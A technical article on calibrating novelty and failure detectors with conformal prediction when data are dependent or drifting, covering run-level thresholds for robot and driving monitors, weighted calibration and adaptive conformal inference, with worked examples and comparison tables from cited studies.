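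The penalty in this proof is of order $\sqrt{t/n}$, where $t$ is the number of steps the dependence lasts and $n$ is the number of calibration examples. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, found that the average error rate exceeds the nominal rate by much less than this. They simulated prediction errors that were moving sums of random noise, with a million trials for each setting, and the excess appeared to be proportional to $t/n$. They then proved a bound of this kind and showed that it can't be improved in general for stationary β-mixing data.

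Ignoring constant factors, the penalty for 1,000 frames with dependence lasting 20 frames is 14 percentage points under the older bound and two points under the newer one. In the one-second example, the average false-alarm rate for a frame from a later second never exceeds ε by more than about 1.9 points at any alarm level, which agrees with the newer bound.

The newer proof relies on what Barber and Pananjady call switch coefficients. A switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of two arrangements of data from a recording. The first arrangement is two pieces separated by a gap, and the second is pieces of the same lengths in the opposite order, with the later piece first. The coefficient is zero for exchangeable data, and small for correlated data if the gap is long enough to make the two pieces nearly independent.

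*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) instead swapped the newest data point with a single earlier one. In video, that could put a frame from a dark tunnel in the middle of a sunny road, making the swap obvious. Moving whole pieces keeps most frames next to their original neighbours. The newer result also covers scores that depend on several recent inputs, such as the score of a video window.

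These results still bound the average false-alarm rate per frame, but they add a penalty to ε, which matters when ε is tiny. One false alarm an hour requires an ε of 1/72,000. If dependence lasts 20 frames, keeping $t/n$ below a tenth of that ε requires 14.4 million calibration frames, or 200 hours of video.

The false-alarm rate of one particular detector needs a separate guarantee. Oliveira and colleagues provide one that, with high probability, limits the share of errors over a long test stretch. A penalty of order $\sqrt{t/n}$ is realistic for this guarantee. The standard deviation of 3.3 points in the one-second example comes from having only 50 independent values, so a better proof cannot remove it.

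These results also don't restore the martingale's false-alarm guarantee. The 43% false-alarm probability assumed exactly uniform p-values, so the average rate per frame was already correct. *Leave a Window Out* (2026), which adapts the jackknife to time series, places Barber and Pananjady's work among studies of a fixed batch of data, whereas a martingale that runs for hours needs a fair bet at every step.

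It is also unclear whether driving meets the conditions. The weather on a given road may be roughly stationary over ten years, with wet and dry spells, but it hardly changes over a single afternoon. An engineer who calibrates on one dry afternoon has seen only one example of the weather, however many frames the camera recorded, and the first wet day will look like a change of distribution. Stocker and colleagues conclude that the ordinary split method is approximately valid for stationary, weakly dependent data, and that changes in the distribution are the real problem. In simulations in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, the ordinary split method fell well short of its target under both gradual drift and sudden changes, and weighting the calibration examples brought it closer.

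### Checking a recording for dependence

The simplest check is to plot the correlation between scores $k$ frames apart for a range of lags $k$. In the one-second example, this autocorrelation $\rho_k$ falls in a straight line from 1 at lag 0 to zero at lag 20. The effective number of independent examples is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k} \rho_k}.$$

For the 1,000 frames, the denominator is 20, so the formula correctly gives 50. Extreme scores may cluster more or less than ordinary ones, so for a detector with one threshold, the engineer should repeat the calculation with a variable that is 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

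The plot can also show cycles. In Han and colleagues' electricity data, the correlation had died away by about four days but rose again to 0.29 at 168 hours (one week).

The Ljung–Box test combines the estimated correlations $\hat\rho_k$ at the first $h$ lags into one number:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat{\rho}_k^{\,2}}{n-k}.$$

If the data are independent, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom, so a large value is evidence of dependence. However, the test doesn't reliably predict whether a martingale will fail. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, the test detected dependence in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised a false alarm in only two. In the weather data, the monitor raised more than 100 alarms in each run, but the test detected no dependence in the forecast errors because a single enormous error had pushed every estimated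 correlation towards zero.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the p-values are uniformly distributed. It ignores their order, so it gives the same result for a recording and a shuffled copy. Its usual significance levels also assume independent data, so it rejects uniformity far too often when each p-value is repeated 20 times.

A more direct check is to run the martingale on recorded normal drives, then again with the scores shuffled. If it raises alarms only in the original order, dependence or drift is responsible. Thinning the recording by increasingly large steps can then show how far apart the frames must be, as long as each thinned sequence is compared with an unthinned stretch of the same length. Thinning also slows the response. With an exponent of 0.5 and p-values of 0.01, a martingale updated on every frame passes 20 after two frames, or a tenth of a second, while one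 updated once a second needs two updates a second apart.

None of these checks can detect dependence that lasts longer than the recording. An hour of video from a foggy morning may look stationary, and only recordings from other days will show how unusual that morning was.

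## Can calibrating on whole trajectories restore the guarantee?

Calibrating on whole trajectories restores the false-alarm guarantee if separate runs are exchangeable. Frames within one drive are strongly correlated, but two drives on different days may be nearly independent. The engineer can therefore reduce each run to a single number and apply the rank argument to runs instead of frames, without assuming anything about how the frames within a run depend on one another.

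### One window per run

CODiT, the video-window detector, partly restores the guarantee. Kaur and colleagues build its calibration set from one randomly chosen window per calibration run, so the calibration windows are independent even though neighbouring windows in a run are not. A window picked at random from a new normal run is exchangeable with them, so each of its p-values is valid. With the 13 calibration runs of the weather test, however, no p-value can be below 1/14.

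However, a monitor has to check every window. A one-minute drive at 20 frames a second contains 1,185 overlapping windows of 16 frames. A valid 5% limit on false alarms for a randomly chosen window allows an average of 59 false alarms in that minute, and it puts no useful limit on the chance of at least one during the drive.

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence of inputs would require an independent calibration set for every input. At 13 runs per set, one minute of driving would require 15,405 runs. They consider this impractical in real time, so they reuse the same sets and expect the average false-alarm rate to be close to ε or higher. Even with fresh calibration sets, the test windows would still be correlated because they all come from one drive.

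### The highest score in a run

A better choice is the highest score. Let $M_i$ be the highest score anywhere in the $i$-th of $n$ normal runs, and let the threshold $\tau$ be the $m$-th highest of these maxima, with $m = \lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor$ as before. A new run raises an alarm at some point exactly when its own highest score, $M_{\text{new}}$, exceeds $\tau$. If the runs are exchangeable, so are the $n+1$ maxima, and therefore

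$$P(\text{any alarm in a normal run}) = P(M_{\text{new}} > \tau) \le \frac{m}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

Nineteen calibration runs are enough for a false-alarm limit of 5% per run, and 99 are enough for 1%. Dividing the 5% evenly among the 600 frames of a 30-second run would instead require a level of 1/12,000 per frame and at least 11,999 calibration runs.

Correlation within a run doesn't make the bound loose either. Lindemann and colleagues note that, if the scores have a continuous distribution, the error probability of a conformal threshold is at most $1/(n+1)$ below its limit. This also applies when the scores are maxima.

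### Robots that change their plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used run-level calibration to monitor robots that had learned tasks by imitating people. The controller was a diffusion policy, a network that randomly samples a short sequence of movements from a range of plausible ones. The robot carries out the first few movements before the network samples a new sequence, so successive sequences overlap in time.

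When a run is going well, successive plans should agree where they overlap. The monitor samples many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance $\hat D_i$ between one set and the next over the shared period. The score adds up these distances from the start of the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i \le t} \hat D_i.$$

Distances can't be negative, so their running total never falls, and its final value is its highest. A threshold calibrated on the final totals of successful runs therefore bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. Laxhammar and Falkman's ship detector relied on the same property.

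For each simulated task, Agia and colleagues calibrated on 50 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. In one task, two mobile robots closed the lids of a box. The table compares three scores, all calibrated the same way, on familiar boxes and boxes of new sizes. A false alarm is any alarm during a successful run.

| Score | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, new sizes | Failures caught, new sizes |
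|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between sets of plans | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Distance between individual plans | 3% | 73% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar images, judged by the pretrained network CLIP | 5% | 100% | 100% |

On familiar boxes, all three false-alarm rates were close to the 5% target. On boxes of new sizes, the image-based detector raised an alarm in every successful run, because the boxes looked different even when the robots could handle them. The disagreement score hardly changed, but not because of the calibration. Agia and colleagues point out that their bound doesn't cover successes under new conditions or missed failures.

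A robot can also fail while following a consistent plan, for instance by putting a cover in the wrong place. In a task where most failures were of this kind, the disagreement score caught only 12% of them. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that checks from video whether the robot is making progress. Together the two monitors caught 88% of failures and raised false alarms in 11% of successful runs. The pair has no proven limit on false alarms because the vision-language model has none.

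An experiment with a real robot pushing a chair had only ten calibration runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or 9.1%. The disagreement score caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

### A threshold that changes during the task

A running total is slow to catch early failures. Suppose the total grows by 1 a second in a normal 20-second run, the threshold is 22, and the total grows by 2 a second once a failure begins. A failure that begins after 10 seconds triggers the alarm 6 seconds later, but one that begins at the start takes 11 seconds to trigger it.

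Scores that don't accumulate have a related problem, because some stages of a task are harder to predict than others. If successful runs score about 2 while the robot grasps an object but only 0.2 while it carries the object, a constant threshold must be high enough for the grasping stage. A score of 1 during carrying then raises no alarm, although it is five times the usual value.

Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a curve. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used such a curve for detectors that they trained and calibrated on successful runs alone. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, describe a version with these steps, given here with the usual $+1$ correction:

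1. Divide the successful calibration runs into groups A and B.
2. From group A, compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a spread $\sigma_t$, which is the largest deviation from the mean at that time after discarding the most extreme runs.
3. For each run $j$ in group B, compute its largest scaled excess over the mean,
$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$
4. Let $h$ be the $m$-th highest $D_j$, where $m = \lfloor \varepsilon(n_B+1) \rfloor$ and $n_B$ is the number of runs in group B.
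5. Raise an alarm when $s_t > \mu_t + h\sigma_t$.

The proof is the same as for the highest score. $D_j$ is one number per run, and a new run crosses the curve at some time exactly when its $D$ exceeds $h$. Group A fixes the shape of the curve, so the same rule applies to the runs in group B and the new run. Only group B counts towards the minimum number of runs.

The threshold curve depends on elapsed time, regardless of which stage of the task the robot has reached. A robot that hesitates for two seconds at the start may still be grasping when most runs have moved on to carrying, and the threshold may already have dropped. If some calibration runs include such pauses, the false-alarm limit still holds, but those runs tend to raise the curve and make the detector less sensitive.

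Xu and colleagues report that their detectors were more accurate and faster than Agia and colleagues' detector. They changed both the score and the threshold, so the comparison can't show how much the curve contributed. Park and colleagues changed only the threshold. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. For the robot controller π0, balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 88.5% with the curve and 72.9% with a constant conformal threshold. For another controller, OpenVLA, it was 85.2% with the curve and 85.0% with the constant threshold.

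A second reported accuracy, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, makes it possible to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates separately for π0. If π0 succeeded in the test runs at its overall rate of 84.2%, the curve caught about 83% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% or 6% of successful runs. The constant threshold caught about 54% of failures and raised false alarms in about 8% of successful runs. Both false-alarm rates were well below the nominal limits, which averaged 20%.

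The calibration sets were small, with at most 35 runs in simulation and 12 on a real robot for the familiar tasks. Park and colleagues put 70% of the runs in group B, so it had about eight real-robot runs. The lowest false-alarm limit that eight runs can guarantee is 1/9, or 11%. Their formula also omits the $+1$ correction, so a 15% limit with eight runs puts $h$ at the second-highest value, which raises the false-alarm probability to 2/9, or 22%.

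### Tasks the monitor has never seen

OpenVLA and π0 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates as high as 80% to 90% on tasks the models were trained for, but only 30% to 60% on new ones. A monitor is therefore most useful on new tasks, for which no calibration runs exist.

*SAFE* trains a small network on the model's internal activity during successful and failed runs, calibrates a threshold curve on successful runs of familiar tasks, and tests the detector on other tasks. One version of the network had an average AUROC of 81.4% on familiar tasks and 78.0% on new ones across four simulated tests. The Mahalanobis distance, a conventional novelty score, did nearly as well on familiar tasks (80.3%) but fell to 67.5% on new ones. AUROC doesn't measure whether the calibrated threshold still kept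 false alarms within its limit.

The same familiar-task runs also helped to choose the detector's settings before they set its threshold, which could make the threshold slightly too low.

Park and colleagues trained their network to push the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in each successful run. This objective is more targeted because a run's highest score determines whether it raises an alarm. They calibrated on familiar tasks and measured balanced accuracy on both familiar and new tasks.

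| Test | Park and colleagues: familiar / new | *SAFE*: familiar / new | Mahalanobis distance: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 85% / 83% | 82% / 78% | 67% / 51% |
| π0, simulated | 89% / 89% | 87% / 80% | 79% / 63% |
| π0.5, simulated | 86% / 71% | 79% / 64% | 64% / 61% |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 97% / 91% | 99% / 80% | 68% / 68% |
| π0.5, real robot in a kitchen | 97% / 97% | 78% / 88% | 78% / 63% |

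The results are encouraging for the learned scores, but they don't show whether the guarantee holds, because a balanced accuracy of 71% could mean no false alarms and 57% of failures missed, or no missed failures and false alarms in 57% of successful runs. Park and colleagues say that exchangeability holds only "approximately" on new tasks. To support this, they note that scores on successful runs looked similar on familiar and new tasks. That is good evidence for the tasks they plotted, but someone who gives the robot a different task won't have that comparison.

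As with day and night driving, the limit applies to the mix of familiar tasks, not to each task. A 5% limit for each of the seven familiar tasks in the first two tests would require 19 successful runs per task, or 133 in all. OpenVLA succeeded in 51% of its runs, so collecting them would take about 260 attempts.

Later work keeps the method and focuses on the score. *FailureSpot* (2026) again calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks and tests on new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026), which studies changes between calibration and deployment, uses a curve that stays a constant distance above the mean.

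### When are runs exchangeable?

Robot experiments come close to satisfying the assumption by design. The experimenter resets the scene before each run and randomises the objects' positions, so the order of the runs matters little. Nobody resets the conditions between a car's drives, so 99 drives in one dry week have the same weather, roadworks and dirt on the lens.

The engineer can calibrate on whole days, using the highest score from each day as one number. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a day, and 19 exchangeable days are enough for a 5% limit. But 19 consecutive days in June contain no snow, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to winter. A new route or a repaired camera causes the same problem.

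A new controller also changes the runs, even when the surroundings stay the same. Park and colleagues used their failure score to steer π0. At each step, the robot carried out whichever of several candidate movements had the lowest predicted risk, which raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. A threshold calibrated on the original controller's runs has no guarantee for the steered runs. Because steering selects for low scores, the old threshold would probably raise fewer false alarms but might miss more failures. The engineer would therefore have to calibrate again with steering on.

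If the robot stops at the first alarm, the limit on the chance of any false alarm still holds because, as with Sinha and colleagues' bound on missed faults, the run follows its usual path until the alarm. But if the robot backs up and tries again after an alarm, the rest of the run no longer resembles the calibration runs, and the limit doesn't cover a second false alarm.

Stopping a run also hides whether it would have succeeded, so the operator can't calculate the false-alarm rate from the logs. That rate rises if engineers recalibrate only on runs that finished without an alarm. All of those runs stayed below the old threshold, so the new threshold is lower and stops another 5% of the successful runs that the old one let through. After ten such recalibrations, the monitor would stop $1 - 0.95^{11}$, or 43%, of the runs that would have succeeded. To avoid this, engineers can record alarms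 without acting on them during a supervised trial and recalibrate on every successful run.

### Longer runs need higher thresholds

A longer run has more chances to produce an unusual score, so the highest score in the run tends to be higher. Suppose the score takes a new, independent value each second and normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate per run, assuming plenty of calibration runs, and the chance of missing a one-second fault whose scores have the same spread but a mean of 4.

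| Length of run | Threshold | Miss rate for a one-second fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| 1 minute | 3.1 | 19% |
| 1 hour | 4.2 | 57% |

A fault that lasts ten seconds gives the monitor ten chances to detect it, so the miss rate in the one-hour run drops to 0.4%. Long runs therefore mainly reduce sensitivity to brief faults. If short and long runs share one threshold, the 5% limit applies to the mixture of runs, and the long runs will usually have more than their share of the false alarms.

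Calibrating on 19 independent runs also leaves a given monitor's true false-alarm rate as uncertain as calibrating on 19 independent images would, even though each run may be an entire flight.

Run-level calibration doesn't reduce the amount of driving needed for a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose drives last half an hour and at most one drive per 100 hours may have a false alarm. That limit is 1 in 200 drives, and calibrating to it takes at least 199 drives, or 99.5 hours. Frame-by-frame calibration would need about the same amount of driving if frames were independent.

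## Do weighted or self-adjusting thresholds keep false alarms under control when conditions change?

Calibrating on whole trajectories still requires future runs to resemble past ones, so it doesn't help when a lens slowly wears or the first snow falls. Weighted calibration gives more weight to the examples that best match current conditions, while adaptive conformal inference adjusts the alarm threshold after every step. Both can adapt to a change in normal conditions, but each gives up part of the original guarantee, and both can come to treat a lasting novelty as normal.

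### Giving recent examples more weight

Each calibration score $s_i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The conformal p-value then adds up weights instead of counting scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}} w_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

The detector still raises an alarm if $p \le \varepsilon$. The same rule written as a threshold is a weighted quantile, the smallest $q$ for which

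$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

with an alarm whenever the new score exceeds $q$. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary conformal calibration. A common choice for drifting data is $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$ with $\rho$ slightly below 1, so that an example's influence fades with age.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proves a bound for this method that assumes nothing about the data:

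$$P(\text{alarm}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}(S, S^{i})}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Here $S$ is the sequence of calibration scores followed by the new one, and $S^i$ is the same sequence with the new score and the $i$-th score swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the limit is ε again. If old examples differ greatly from the new input, giving them small weights keeps them from adding much to the limit. The engineer has to fix the weights before looking at the data.

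Suppose the engineers collect one independent normal score a day for a year. The scores are Gaussian, their average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, and ε is 5%. Because the drift is known, we can calculate the distances exactly.

| Weights | Actual false-alarm rate | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13% | 37% |
| ρ = 0.99 | 8% | 21% |

Weighting removes more than half of the excess, but the better limit is still over four times the target. The same paper also reports a test on Australian electricity-use records. Coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

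Stronger weighting follows drift more closely but leaves fewer examples to set the threshold. With a long record, the smallest possible p-value is about $1-\rho$, so a detector with ε = 0.05 can never raise an alarm if ρ is 0.95 or lower. A detector with ε = 0.001 needs ρ above 0.999, which makes the average example about 1,000 steps old.

### Why nobody knows the distances

The engineers have only one recorded sequence. To measure how far today's scores have moved from last March's, they would need many scores from today and would have to know that those inputs were normal. Choosing ρ therefore means guessing how fast conditions change, and no single value suits both gradual lens wear and a sudden shower.

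Comparing scores instead of images makes the distances smaller, because a score may ignore harmless changes such as bare trees. The engineer still can't calculate the limit and can only hope it is small.

### When the change is known

Sometimes the engineers know how the mix of normal inputs has changed. *Conformal prediction under covariate shift* is the usual name for this case, in which inputs become more or less common but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. A novelty score depends only on the input, so the detector needs only the likelihood ratio

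$$r(x) = \frac{f_{\text{service}}(x)}{f_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

which says how much more common an input is in service than in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score in proportion to this ratio. The new input gets a weight too:

$$p = \frac{r(x_{\text{new}}) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}} r(x_i)}{r(x_{\text{new}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)}.$$

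With the correct ratio, the false-alarm probability is again at most ε for each new normal input, averaged over calibration sets.

The detector that raised false alarms on 0.2% of day frames and 8.2% of night frames had an overall rate of 1% when a tenth of the frames were taken at night. If half the frames are taken at night in winter, the rate rises to 4.2%. Weighting day frames by 5/9 and night frames by 5 restores the 1% limit for the winter mix. Separate thresholds for day and night would work better here because they don't depend on the mix. Weighting by likelihood ratios is more useful when the change doesn't divide into a few categories.

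Weighting again leaves less usable data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that it makes the error rate more variable, as if the calibration set were smaller. A common estimate of the effective size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i r(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i r(x_i)^2},$$

which is 360 for 900 day frames and 100 night frames with the weights above. If night had supplied only 10 of the 1,000 frames, each would need a weight of 50. A new night frame would then have a p-value of at least 50/1,050, or 4.8%, so at ε = 0.01 it could never raise an alarm.

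An error in the ratio $r$ also breaks the guarantee. Software can estimate $r$ by training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from recent service images, but if the recent images include fog, the estimate will include fog in the new normal mix. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method also assumes the service distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. A car that slows down after an alarm violates this assumption, because the threshold, which comes from the calibration data, then affects which images the camera records.

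### Adjusting the alarm level after every step

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dispense with distances and ratios. Their method was designed for prediction intervals, which make an error when they miss the true value. Let $e_t$ be 1 if there is an error at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let ε be the target error rate. The working level $\varepsilon_t$, which sets the threshold at step $t$, then changes by

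$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - e_t).$$

With ε = 0.05 and a step size γ of 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.0095 and makes the next interval wider. Each step without an error raises the level by 0.0005, so nineteen such steps offset one error.

Whatever the data do, after $T$ steps the observed error rate satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \varepsilon\right| \le \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\, 1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

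The proof only needs bounds on the level. If the level falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and errors stop until the level recovers. If it exceeds 1, every step counts as an error and the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since its net change is $\gamma$ times the sum of $(\varepsilon - e_t)$, that sum stays bounded too.

With a starting level of 0.05, the bound allows the error rate to deviate from its target by up to 0.096 after 1,000 steps and 0.0096 after 10,000. At 20 frames a second, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds, and the error rate can then be anywhere from 0 to 14.6%. After 10,000 steps, or just over eight minutes, it can be between 4.0% and 6.0%.

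The limit on excess errors is tighter. Lin and colleagues state the two sides of a similar bound separately, and the same derivation gives at most $(\varepsilon_1+\gamma)/\gamma = 6$ errors more than the target, or at most 56 errors in 1,000 steps. Most of the permitted deviation is toward too few errors.

The bound holds however strongly the frames depend on one another, but it applies only to the error rate averaged over time. A monitor that makes errors throughout three minutes of every hour has an error rate of 5%, even if those three minutes are the only ones with rain. A larger γ makes the threshold adapt faster to changes but also swing more. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 shares, with a target error rate of 10%. The adaptive method kept the local error rate near its target for all 12, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008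 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed badly.

### How a detector gets used to fog

A share price's volatility is known the next day, so the software can check each interval. But when a novelty detector raises an alarm, it gets no label showing whether the input was normal. An engineer who applies the adaptive rule without labels therefore has to set $e_t = 1$ for every alarm, correct or false, and the rule then steers the rate of all alarms towards 5%.

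Suppose a car enters fog, and every foggy frame scores higher than all 999 calibration scores. With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, the detector raises an alarm on the first six frames, which pushes the level below zero. It then stays silent for 16 frames while the level recovers, and after that it flags one frame in 20 for as long as the fog lasts. Within a third of a second, the detector starts missing almost all the foggy frames, even though they are no less novel than before.

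The tighter limit allows at most 506 alarms in 10,000 frames, whether correct or false. If all 10,000 frames are foggy, the detector must miss at least 9,494 of them, however good its score is.

Weighted calibration has the same weakness if new inputs join the calibration set automatically. With a long record, ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, only the first five novel frames are certain to raise an alarm. By the sixth, the earlier foggy frames can carry enough weight that another one raises no alarm.

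Absorption is more dangerous when the alarm has to stay on to keep the car in a cautious mode than when the first alarm triggers a lasting response, such as handing control to the driver, because the car then no longer depends on later alarms. A smaller step size only delays absorption. With γ = 0.0001, the alarms in the fog example continue for about 26 seconds, but the permitted deviation takes nearly 14 hours of driving to shrink to 0.0096, instead of eight minutes. Freezing the level after an alarm keeps the detector sensitive, but the long-run bound no longer applies, and false alarms after a harmless change may never end.

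Labels solve the problem. If someone checks recorded drives and the software updates the level only on those confirmed as normal, any alarm on those drives is false, so the bound applies to the false-alarm rate. But at one such drive a day, 1,000 updates take almost three years.

### Racing-car monitors that can check their predictions

A monitor can get labels automatically if it predicts something that the system soon measures. Lin and colleagues, whose cartpole experiment showed that novelty is often harmless, built such a monitor for two simulated racing cars. It predicts the car's next five positions from its last five, then calculates how much the car's distance from every obstacle will exceed a minimum. It raises an alarm if this predicted clearance is smaller than a safety margin.

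Five steps later, the monitor compares the predicted clearance with the actual one. It counts an error if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin. After an error, adaptive conformal inference widens the margin, which makes alarms more frequent. The monitor therefore becomes more cautious when new conditions cause errors, which is the opposite of the feedback in the fog example.

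Wider margins also cause more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues added incremental learning. The system saves episodes with large prediction errors, groups similar ones and trains an extra predictor for each group. As the car drives, the system uses the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent movement. It also keeps the original predictor, so training on difficult corners doesn't make predictions worse on straight sections.

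One car drove through a square corridor 1.5 metres wide, using distance measurements from 21 lidar rays. The researchers removed five rays or added noise to all 21. The second car had trained with one other vehicle on the track and then had to race with up to five. In the table, recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Each cell gives recall first.

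| Monitor | Five rays missing | Noisy lidar | Up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive margin and incremental learning | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

The combined monitor caught nearly all violations and gave an average warning of at least 4.7 steps, out of a possible five. But on the crowded track, about 41% of its alarms were false. The extra predictors also had to learn from episodes recorded under the changed conditions, which took thousands of passes over the data in the corridor tests. A car encountering those conditions for the first time would have only the adaptive margin.

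With five rays missing, the adaptive margin didn't improve recall. The fixed margin was already large enough for 88% of predictions, close to the 90% target, so the adaptive rule had little error to correct. The monitor still missed 44% of violations. The original predictor did worst at the corners, but errors there have the same weight in the long-run bound as errors on a straight, so the average can be acceptable even when errors occur at the moments that matter most.

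Lin and colleagues also tested robust conformal prediction, which keeps a guarantee for each prediction as long as the distribution changes by no more than a chosen amount. They could allow for a distance of at most 0.08 in the corridor and 0.03 on the track. The estimated total variation distances between calibration and later scores were 0.14 and 0.16 even under familiar conditions, and reached 0.45 with five other cars. Without incremental learning, the robust margin covered only 36% to 52% of predictions. A change in the distribution can't fully explain this low coverage, because a robust margin should be at least as wide as the ordinary margin calculated from the same scores, and the ordinary margin covered far more predictions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the robust method, but the distances show how hard it is to choose a safe limit in advance.

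The long-run guarantee was also loose over these short runs. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, it allowed an error rate as high as 20.5% over 200 steps, the longest run in the corridor. The monitor received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, whereas in a real car, a fault in the camera network could corrupt both the prediction and the measurement used to check it.

### Learning the weights from past errors

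In April 2026, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues presented a weighted detector for industrial signals in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*. It forecasts each signal with a time-series foundation model, a network trained on so many kinds of data that it can forecast a new signal without further training. The detector uses the size of the forecast error as its score and ranks it among past errors using the weighted p-value.

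The software learns the weights instead of fixing them with a formula. After every 10 measurements, it adjusts them to bring recent p-values closer to a uniform distribution. It measures the mismatch with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which here equals the gap between the alarm rate and the nominal level, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Each weight applies to errors of a particular age, so the method can learn to weight errors from one full cycle ago more heavily than those from half a cycle ago. The weights must add up to at least 99, which keeps the smallest possible p-value near 1%.

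Each measurement is forecast 15 times, from one to 15 steps ahead, and the detector takes the median of the forecasts' p-values. An alarm at level ε requires at least eight of the 15 p-values to be at or below ε. Even if each p-value is valid, their dependence can raise the false-alarm probability to $15\varepsilon/8$, or 9.4% for a nominal 5%.

The bound with the total variation distances doesn't cover the learned weights either, since it requires weights that don't depend on the data. The case for this method therefore depends on experiments. Martinez Gil and colleagues tested it with three forecasting models on seven public collections of time series, including the Yahoo and NAB anomaly benchmarks. They compared it with a fixed conformal threshold and one based on a Gaussian distribution. The table gives the average share of normal points that raised an alarm.

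| Forecasting model | Learned weights | Fixed conformal threshold | Gaussian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 7.7% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| TTM | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| TiRex | 8.4% | 10.7% | 11.9% |

For each method, the researchers used the labels to pick the alarm level with the best detection score, then reported the false-alarm rate at that level rather than at one chosen in advance. The gap between this rate and the nominal level is a better test of calibration. It averaged 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points with learned weights and 3.8 to 4.4 with the fixed conformal threshold. One of the two detection scores used point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous segment as detected if it contains a single alarm, so its high values of around 90% give little information about how long the alarms lasted.

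In simulations, the average of a signal either drifted at random or jumped by one standard deviation every 500 steps. Learned weights produced more accurate p-values than equal weights on the last 2,000 scores or a fixed set of 100. But the test treated each new average as normal, so forgetting the old one quickly improved the results. On real signals, Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that the detector "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution" and count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. That may suit a maintenance engineer who wants one notice when a pump's behaviour changes, but in a car that drives into fog, the alarms would stop while the fog was still there.

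### Which promise each method keeps

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the original because it holds only on average over the data stream. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Method | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | At most ε for each normal input, with a finite calibration set | The ratio is correct |
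| Fixed weights that favour recent examples | Approximately ε for each input | The weighted distances are small |
| Adaptive level, errors observed | Long-run error rate near ε | The measurements used to check predictions are correct |
| Adaptive level, alarms counted as errors | Long-run rate of all alarms near ε | None |
| Learned weights of Martinez Gil and colleagues | Approximately ε in experiments, with no proof for the learned weights | New signals behave like those tested |

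Only the unlabelled adaptive detector has a false-alarm guarantee that holds without any condition on the data, but it can meet that guarantee by raising no alarm for 95% of a fog bank.
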